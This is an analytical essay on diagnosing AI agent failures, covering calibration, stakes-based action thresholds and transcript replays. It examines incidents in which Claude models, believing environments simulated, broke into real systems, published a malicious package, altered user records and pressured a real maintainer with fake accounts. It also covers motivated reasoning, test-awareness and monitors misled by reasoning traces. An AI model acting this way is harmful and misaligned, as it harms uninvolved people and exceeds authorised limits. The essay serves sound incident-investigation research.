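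*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats many kinds of failure as forms of miscalibration. Its examples include invented court cases and sycophancy, in which a model gives up what it knows to agree with a mistaken user. It describes sycophancy as too much confidence in the user and too little in the model's own knowledge. This broad definition may be a good way to think about training, but it fits nearly every failure, so it can't help an investigator tell them apart. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also proves that a model can fabricate without being miscalibrated.

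A compromise is to record confidence as a second label. The hasty folder check would be labelled "misjudged environment state: known; miscalibrated confidence: potential". Investigators might add the second label to every case, since any system that acts on a false belief was confident enough to act. They should add it only if comparable cases show that the confidence was too high, and if the right level of confidence would have changed what the system or the user did. Confidence would then be the only label in the chatbot's diagnosis. This is a little untidy, but it keeps the cases in which overconfidence was the only fault and still shows where other false beliefs came from.

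### Why one incident is not enough

A well-calibrated system that is 99% sure on 10,000 occasions will be wrong about 100 times. To the people harmed, each of those errors will look like overconfidence. Investigators also hear mainly about the cases that went wrong, so they can learn very little from a confident error about how often the system is right when it is that confident.

To establish miscalibration, an investigator would need a set of comparable cases that meets these conditions:

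- The model version, system prompt and tools are the same as in the incident.
- The cases involve the same kind of judgement at a similar difficulty. For the photographer, they might be pairs of folders with similar names, with true duplicates about as common as they are on real disks.
- Nobody selected the cases because of how they turned out.
- The system gives its confidence in the same form, and at the same point in the job, as it did in the incident.
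- Someone can find out the truth without relying on the system.

Pooling different kinds of questions can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 100 tax questions and gets 60 right, then gives 80% on each of 100 spelling questions and gets them all right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall because 160 of its 200 answers are right, but it is overconfident about tax. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) addresses this by calibrating separately for different groups of inputs.

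Choosing cases to test calibration is harder with agents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines an agent's confidence at each step as the chance that the whole job will succeed, because several different next steps may be acceptable. It warns that pooled scores mix the agent's ability to predict the outcome with the effects of task difficulty and how far the agent has got. An agent could also be well calibrated about whether it will finish a job but badly calibrated about whether one folder is a copy, so the investigator needs cases that test the belief behind the harm.

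The number of cases needed to detect miscalibration depends on the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated system that is 99% sure in each of 100 cases should make about one error, and would make four or more only about 2% of the time. A hundred cases are therefore usually enough to show that such a system is overconfident if it is actually wrong 10% of the time. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 1% rate takes about a thousand cases.

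### The threshold for acting

Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't settle whether a system should act. Let *p* be the probability that it is right, *B* the gain if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. The expected result of acting is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when

p > L/(B + L)

Suppose the disk space is worth $5 to the photographer, and losing the only edited pictures would cost her $50,000 in refunds and lost work. The confidence threshold for deleting the folder is then 50,000/50,005, or about 0.9999. If the assistant is 99% sure, the expected result of deleting it is 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $50,000, a loss of about $495. If the assistant is also calibrated, its 99% confidence is correct, and the error lies in its decision to delete the folder.

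An investigator who knows the stakes can therefore compare the system's confidence with the threshold:

| Confidence before acting | Do comparable cases support it? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Yes | Error of decision |
| Below the threshold | No, it was too high | Error of decision, with miscalibration as well |
| Above the threshold | No, the true rate is below the threshold | Miscalibrated confidence |
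| Above the threshold | Yes | Neither; a reasonable risk that went badly |

The last row matters because some harms will follow from sensible decisions. The assistant may also have misjudged the environment state and so been wrong about the stakes. For example, if it thought the photographer had a backup, it would have expected almost no loss and used a much lower threshold.

By the same calculation, at 99%, a check that reliably reveals the truth is better than deleting at once or doing nothing if it costs less than $4.95. A full comparison of the files would cost far less.

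Ji and colleagues' results suggest that agents don't adjust for the stakes in this way.

### How well current systems are calibrated

On short questions, the best models match their confidence to outcomes about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The paper used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

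Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always saying "25%". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, was the worst at 0.367. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. A separate comparison of confidence with accuracy showed that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

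Calibration errors are larger on harder questions. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, the top model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points, while the second-place model gets 46.5% right with an error of only 20 points. When the test came out, models typically had errors above 80 points. But the test includes only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which would make even a fairly well-calibrated model look overconfident.

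Agents are often badly overconfident when they predict their own success. For 100 software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had each model judge fixes written by an agent running on the same model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chances and then tried to settle them.

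| Model | Task | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software fixes (Kaddour and colleagues) | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software fixes (Kaddour and colleagues) | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software fixes (Kaddour and colleagues) | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 62% | 10% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its own estimates implied that it would solve about 54. If the estimates were right and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer would be about 1 in 10²⁴. Some of the problems had similar proofs, so the outcomes weren't fully independent, but the gap is much too large for that to explain. The way the model chose the problems probably matters more, because a list of problems picked for their high estimates will contain many overestimates.

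The estimates still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with a ranking score of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the scores for judging finished fixes were only 0.51 to 0.58, so the models could barely tell good fixes from bad ones.

Smaller models seem to be more overconfident. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), close to its prediction, but Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

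Doubts during a job can be misleading too. Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents partway through their work to estimate their chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. It fell about as much on successful jobs as on failed ones. An investigator who finds a worried remark in the middle of a log shouldn't assume that the agent had noticed the error.

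### What training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated internal probabilities. If a model gives some group of answers too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training pushes the model to do so. Later training can make the probabilities less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's internal probabilities too.

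The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fits this pattern. It predicts that a model trained only to predict text will be calibrated about the meaning of its answers, as long as it can tell from the question how those answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

A model's calibration depends heavily on what its later training rewards. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Claude Opus 4.6's results on ConfidenceBench suggest that a model can still state its confidence fairly accurately after modern training.

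### How well the remedies work

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring tests differently. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and would get 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for "I don't know" and lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is the earlier rule for acting with B = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), which puts the threshold exactly at *t*. They call these thresholds confidence targets and want them in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test of hallucination would have little influence. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed in 2025, nine marked answers only as right or wrong.

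Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and deducts none for declining. This is an improvement, but it still rewards a model for answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is much too low a threshold for an action like deleting someone's files.

Abstention prevents errors but also withholds right answers. Artificial Analysis defines a hallucination rate as the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly that it answered wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but a model that declined every question would score 0%. How often a model should abstain depends on the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives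 more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. If one wrong answer harms a user as much as nine right ones help, Mythos 5 would probably be the better choice for such questions.

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a large reward for a confident right answer and a large penalty for a confident wrong one, so that a model maximises its reward by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same property. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% confidence gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. *CALIBER* (2026) rewards accurate confidence both before and after the model reasons, and reports good results for models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. An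 estimate made before the work starts is more useful for deciding whether to let an agent begin.

Correcting the numbers afterwards is cheaper. If a model's answers at 90% confidence have been right only 50% of the time, software can replace 90% with 50%. For GPT-5.2-Codex's judgements of finished fixes, Kaddour and colleagues found that this kind of correction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model could hardly tell good fixes from bad ones, so the corrected number was probably close to 35% for nearly all of them. Such a number is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone choose which fixes to accept. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the error only to 0.30 and more than doubled the cost of a review, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it also seemed to improve the ranking, from 0.55 to 0.64. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates confidence from the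 agent's whole run, and reports better calibration and ranking than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

**Confidence thresholds based on stakes** address errors of decision, which better calibration alone would not fix. The person or company using the agent usually has to set these thresholds, because the agent may not know how important a folder is. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models reliably follow a stated threshold, so software should enforce it for destructive actions.

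Very high thresholds are hard to use, however, because confirming that a system is right 99.99% of the time, at the usual 95% level of certainty, takes about 30,000 comparable cases without an error. Reducing the loss is often easier. If the photographer had a backup and restoring the pictures would take $10 worth of her time, the threshold would fall to 10/15, or about 0.67. Even the quick check of file names, which is right about four times in five, would then be good enough.

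## Testing a diagnosis by re-running the incident

If a false belief caused a harmful action, giving the system the truth should change the action. When the system may have misread what the user wanted, an investigator can test this by restating the request clearly. Resampling can test any belief at any moment in a long job. The investigator runs the model again from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence that came before that point, and checks whether it acts differently.

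Replays can contradict the model's own explanation. Suppose an assistant writes that a folder is a copy and deletes it, but deletes it just as often in replays where it has written that the folder may not be a copy. Its stated belief was then not its operative belief, meaning the one its action depended on.

### Resampling step by step

Suppose the photographer's assistant deleted her folder at eleven because it relied on its outdated nine o'clock comparison. An investigator who has the full transcript could test that diagnosis:

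1. Cut the transcript just before the delete command.
2. Run the same model from that point 20 times with nothing changed, and count the deletions.
3. Insert a new comparison showing that the folders now differ, and run it another 20 times.
4. As a control, insert a comparison of two unrelated folders and run it 20 times more.
5. In every run, record what the model writes about the folders as well as what it does.

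If the model deletes the folder in 18 of the unedited runs, 17 of the control runs and only one of the runs with the new comparison, the outdated comparison very probably caused the deletion. Step 5 is included because the test shows nothing if the edit fails to change the belief.

| Stated belief after the edit | Harmful action after the edit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Stops | The false belief caused the action |
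| Corrected | Continues | The action did not depend on the stated belief, or enough doubt remained to permit it |
| Unchanged | Continues | The edit was too weak to test anything |
| Unchanged | Stops | The edit worked in some other way, for example because the model read it as an order |

If a replay stops after the model's next command, everything the model has read, apart from the edit, comes from the real incident. A longer replay shows more of what the model would have done, but its commands need results before it can continue. Running them for real could repeat the harm, so researchers usually have a second model make up the results.

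### Four other ways to find out what a model believed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses resampling and four other methods to examine incidents in which the company's Claude models attacked real systems during security tests.

The most obvious method is to read the reasoning trace. It shows the reasons the model gave at the time, but models don't write down everything that affects their actions. The reasoning can also persuade whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model, flagged about 1% of the actions in the worst incident when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, the commands and their results.

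An investigator can also pause the transcript, insert a question such as "Could this affect real people?", and sample the answers. The answers depend on the wording, as when Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read.

Researchers can test for bias by giving each tool result, out of context, to a fresh copy of the same model and asking what the result indicates. If the fresh copies read the results correctly, the original model was able to understand them. But the fresh copies lack information that may have given the original model a good reason to read the results differently.

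Interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used one that turns this activity into a paragraph of description and another that scores how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The first can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only scores for single words. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Some also described the model as building a justification, but the model was writing an argument at those moments, so these descriptions may only have reflected the text. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

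Anthropic says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. I would put resampling first for distinguishing the beliefs a model states from the beliefs it acts on. Traces and answers are reliable only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which is what is in doubt.

### Anthropic's July explanation and its withdrawal

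Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which meant breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden information. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

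Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise, which they held "arguably reasonably" given what the prompts told them. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Most of this would count as a misjudged environment state under the five-way sort.

Within weeks, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, still blamed poor operational security but added "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment then withdrew the July explanation. It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, with the models reading evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and to recklessness, with the models still trying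 to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. It still regards the misconfiguration as the immediate cause.

Anthropic had complete logs in July, including the reasoning traces, and still got the explanation wrong because it took the traces at face value.

The replays in the September assessment separate three incidents that looked alike in July:

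| Model | What it treated as true | Edit to the transcript | Replays in which it went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Clearer signs of the real internet | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | A line stating that the host is live and public | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | Its targets belong to the exercise | None | 94.5% |
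| Internal research model | Its targets belong to the exercise | A fictional company in place of the real one | 100% |
| Internal research model | Its targets belong to the exercise | "This is real" written into its reasoning | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company is in scope | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company is in scope | A record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company is in scope | A banner forbidding access | About 23% |
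| Opus 4.7 | A real company is in scope | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

The rates can be compared only within one model, because "went on" means something different for each. For Mythos 5 it means acting outside its test environment within five turns, and for the internal model it means not standing down within ten actions. For Opus 4.7 it includes just reading the real company's public pages.

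### Mythos 5 and the same evidence in and out of context

Mythos 5 reached the real internet early in a run of nearly 1,900 actions. It published a harmful software package on a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package before the registry removed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

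Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026, and never seriously reconsidered.

Anthropic showed each tool result to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% likely came from real systems. The original model had clearly read the evidence that way in three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

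The contrast between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each result looked real, but nobody asked the original model. The original had also read in its prompt that there was no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to doubt signs of the real internet. The standard rule for updating a belief shows how much difference this could make:

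odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if real ÷ chance of the evidence if simulated)

Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 1 to 1,000 that the internet is real. A result that is ten times more likely on the real internet raises them only to 1 to 100, so the model could reasonably keep believing it was in a simulation. But three such independent results bring the odds to even, and Mythos 5 saw far more than three. The best defence of its belief is that the results weren't independent, since one very good replica would explain them all. That defence gets weaker as the replica has to include more, such as working payment pages and security companies' scanners.

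Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions also changed suspiciously. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%.

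Researchers then used resampling to test whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation affected its action. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, so the edit worked, but the share in which it acted didn't noticeably change. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real registry or "a very complete simulation", and that it was "proceeding regardless".

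This is strong evidence against the July explanation, but it doesn't show that the belief was irrelevant. When researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never used its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The two results are consistent if Mythos 5 would act whenever there was any chance left that it was in a simulation. A model that acts on so small a chance is reckless, and better evidence would help only if it removed all doubt.

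### The internal model that stopped

The internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the target, reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

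The model had misread its evidence. Fresh copies judged 66% of the observations from its testing period to be signs of the real internet, while the original had judged 31% to be. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the mistake was not a fluke.

Its decision to stop may have been one. In July Anthropic had presented it as an encouraging sign that newer models respond better, but when researchers replayed the moment of recognition, the model stood down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. How reassuring this is depends on whether its chances of stopping are independent. If it had a fresh 5.5% chance in every ten actions, the chance of having stopped after *n* such stretches would be

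1 − 0.945ⁿ

This reaches one half after about 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the chances are closely linked, so that a replay that continues once tends to keep continuing, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Still, the belief clearly affected the action. The model never stood down when a fictional company replaced the real one, and always did when its reasoning was edited to say that the situation was real. The second edit is very strong because it inserts the conclusion directly into the model's reasoning. It shows that the model would act on the truth once it accepted it, but not that ordinary evidence would convince it.

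### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 didn't think its target was simulated. The exercise used a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. After failing against the intended target, Opus 4.7 found the real company's website, noted that it was real, and attacked it anyway, downloading and altering user records.

When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked, 89% of Opus 4.7's answers described the company as real, and 75% described the model as authorised to access the system. The usual assumption was that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. In replays, questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission came up only 1.5% of the time.

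Signs that the model lacked permission had a large effect, while a record showing that the business had existed for years had almost none, as one would expect if the model already had that information. Misread intent fits this incident well because the model acted on a belief about what the organisers had authorised.

Different edits would have made the test easier to interpret. A banner forbidding access corrects a false belief about permission, but it is also an order, and a model might obey it even if it had no prior belief about permission. A plain statement that the company had no connection with the exercise would have tested the belief without giving an order.

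Opus 4.7 also made a bad decision given its own uncertainty. When Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence among several explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that the target company had nothing to do with the exercise. A 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company should have been enough to make it stop and ask.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to see what they can do, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to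 press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI was more cautious than Anthropic at first. In August it said it didn't yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI answered that question in October with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the worst run.

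The researchers edited the summary that the harness gives a model when its transcript has grown too long. The original summary called the maintainer a "persona", so they first replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and one stated that the attack would not help Mythos 5 reach its goal. They tested nine numbers of clarifications, running each model 25 times with each number, for up to 50 turns per run.

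After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether the attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate of continuing is probably at least 89%. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These replays seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single unambiguous line stopped the original attack every time. The incidents were different, and Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. But the position of the correction may matter more, because Anthropic's line was in the latest tool result, while AISI's clarifications were in a long summary that still listed the attack among its next steps.

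Another Anthropic experiment supports this explanation. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that it could interact only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% after one further turn of its own work, and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. Because of it, an investigator who inserts the truth at the wrong place could mistakenly conclude that it makes no difference.

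Other models showed the same mismatch between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear mismatch. Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected it was taking an alignment test.

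METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR had published neither review by the end of October 2026, so the detailed accounts still came from the company that built the model and the institute that ran one of the tests. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its reading of that run.

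### What can go wrong in a replay

Chance affects the original incident as well as the replays. A rare failure may not recur in 20 replays, and an investigator might then wrongly decide that they had misunderstood the transcript. Given the 5.5% result for the internal model, the run that made the news may have been unusual.

The rates also depend on how researchers score the replays. In Anthropic's comparison of several models, Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan on the next turn in about 77% of replays that started from the point where it had committed to that plan. In the experiment with added signs of realism, it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of unedited replays from the same point. The two experiments counted different things, and language models did most of the scoring, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single rate.

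A replay keeps whatever the model did before the cut. By then the model may have worked towards an attack for hundreds of actions, and it may persist partly because it is continuing a pattern already in the text. Restarting the job from the beginning avoids this, but then the model may never reach the situation that mattered.

The hardest problem arises when the belief being tested is "this is simulated", because a safe replica is a simulation and so makes the belief true. Anthropic built exercises resembling the incidents and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The result shows what the model considers acceptable in a simulation, but not whether it would have recognised a real system.

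Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for this reason. In their separate set of 100 simulated exercises, it wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its tool results were simulated in only 9% of the incident replays, so the problem is smaller there.

Suspicion of a test can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Mythos 5 said it might be in an alignment test in 2% of the runs in those exercises, and newer Claude models said this much more often. The newer models attacked far less, but AISI can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

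Even two careful replicas can give very different figures. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 1% of AISI's exercises, but did something severely harmful in 31% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's measure is broader, and its software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Opus 5 would behave this way in ordinary use.

Replays that stop after one command largely avoid the problem of the replica, because the model has seen only genuine results and whatever the investigator added. They are better when the disputed belief is about whether something is real. But they need the original model version, the full transcript and the harness, so usually only the developer can run them or allow someone else to.

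### Whether motivated false belief is a sixth source

The internal model had read the information it needed. It invented no documents and knew that it should attack only the exercise's targets. "Misjudged environment state" describes what its false belief was about, but not how it arose. If Anthropic is right, the model concluded that it was in a sealed replica partly because a replica would let it continue. That would be a motivated false belief, one that a system reaches because it permits the system's task, and none of the five sources covers it.

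The best argument for adding a sixth source is that new evidence, which should fix an outdated reading, may not be enough here. In replays where Anthropic showed the internal model only unambiguous signs of the real internet, the model accepted them and left those targets alone. But it then always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, so correcting one belief had not removed its reason for forming the next.

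Another experiment provides some direct evidence of a motive. Researchers gave the internal model a way to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every replay from the point where its target disappeared, the model then gave up within four turns. The option changed what the model stood to gain from its belief, while the evidence about the internet stayed the same. The test is imperfect because the new instruction also hinted that environments sometimes fail. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has not yet replayed, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It then decided that a stranger's machine was part of the exercise and attacked it.

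Järviniemi and colleagues add that the models' invalid arguments all supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred from a file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers have such files. I find this pattern less convincing than the exit option. The maintainer was real, so a model arguing for the truth had good arguments available, and bad arguments would tend to support the false conclusion even if the model had no motive to reach it.

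One argument against a sixth source is that simpler explanations may be enough. The models in Anthropic's incidents were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and a model can keep its first conclusion through inertia. Training may also have taught them to expect simulations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, so guessing "simulated" when unsure would usually have been correct. AISI's replays also fit inertia better than motive in one respect, since Mythos 5 continued an attack that it described in its own summary as useless for the task.

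Another objection is that a belief formed to permit an action may not cause the action. Mythos 5 acted as often when it wrote that the target might be real as when it didn't. In such cases, the harm came mainly from recklessness, and adding a sixth source of false belief would overstate the belief's role.

An experiment could help show whether a model kept a false belief because it was convenient or because it came first. Investigators could put the model in a simulated exercise where attacking the target is allowed, but tell it at the start that the target is real and off limits. They would then show it growing evidence that the target is simulated. If the model tends to stick with its first belief, it should be slow to change its mind here too. If it favours convenient beliefs, it should quickly stop believing that the target is real, even though in the original incident it kept believing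 that the target was simulated.

Until someone runs such a test, it seems better to record motive as a second label, as with miscalibrated confidence, than to add a sixth source. The internal model's incident would then be labeled "misjudged environment state: known; motivated: potential". For Mythos 5, both labels should stay at "potential", with recklessness recorded beside them as a cause outside this classification.

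## Choosing a remedy when several sources fit

An investigation can end with two or three sources that all fit, sometimes because the record is too thin to rule any of them out and sometimes because several errors contributed. *AgentRx* includes 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and work with files. Annotators found 295 failures in total, and 68% of the runs had at least two.

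In the photographer's case, one error could lead to another like this:

1. At step 3, the assistant writes that her backup program keeps its copies in folders ending in "-2". This was true when the assistant's training ended, but a later release changed it.
2. At step 9, it lists the disk, sees "Wedding-2" and notes that the folder is a backup of "Wedding".
3. At step 14, it skips the file comparison in its plan, because it sees no point in comparing a backup with the original.
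4. At step 20, it deletes "Wedding-2".

An outdated fact led the assistant to misjudge the state of the disk. Correcting either error would have saved the pictures, so both are causes under the counterfactual test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar chain in software work, in which an out-of-date document leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries it out faithfully, and a sound check finds the problem too late.

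### Recording more than one source

One option is to record the earliest error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use this rule for Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they record the earliest:

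t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

For the photographer's assistant, t* is 3 and the source is outdated knowledge. This rule suits people who count sources across many incidents, because everyone is looking for the same thing. It also suits developers who want to know what to change in training.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest point where failure becomes inevitable, which may come after the earliest error. If a later step was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that later step. The assistant's plan included a comparison, so under their rule the decisive error is probably skipping it at step 14. Two teams could therefore agree on every fact in the log and still name different steps as the decisive error.

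Another option is to record the error that is easiest to prevent. Comparing two folders takes a few seconds of computer time, while keeping a model up to date on every backup program never ends. This information helps an engineer who has to choose a fix this week, but recording only the easiest error to prevent leaves the history of the incident incomplete. An entry that reads only "misjudged environment state" would omit the fact that the assistant is still wrong about the backup program. Next month it might assure the photographer that her pictures are safely backed up, and comparing folders before each deletion would not prevent that. Which error is easiest to prevent also depends on who does the work. A company can easily add a notice telling users to check everything, but this moves the work to the users.

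Investigators can also record every source with a probability. Kim and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures, and the researchers ranked the steps by the share of experts who marked them. People debugging the system can start with the steps all three experts blamed. However, a share of experts isn't a probability, because two of the three experts may have made the same mistake.

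The investigator should record what the probabilities refer to. In the chain above, the outdated fact and the misjudged disk were both necessary for the harm, so each could have a probability close to 1. If the investigator is instead choosing between rival explanations, only one of which is true, the probabilities have to add up to 1. Someone who reads 0.6 and 0.3 without knowing what they refer to could easily choose the wrong remedy.

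*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence can't separate the plausible causes. That is more honest than guessing, but it discards useful partial findings. An investigator may be unable to decide between environment and intent but still be fairly sure that the assistant didn't invent anything.

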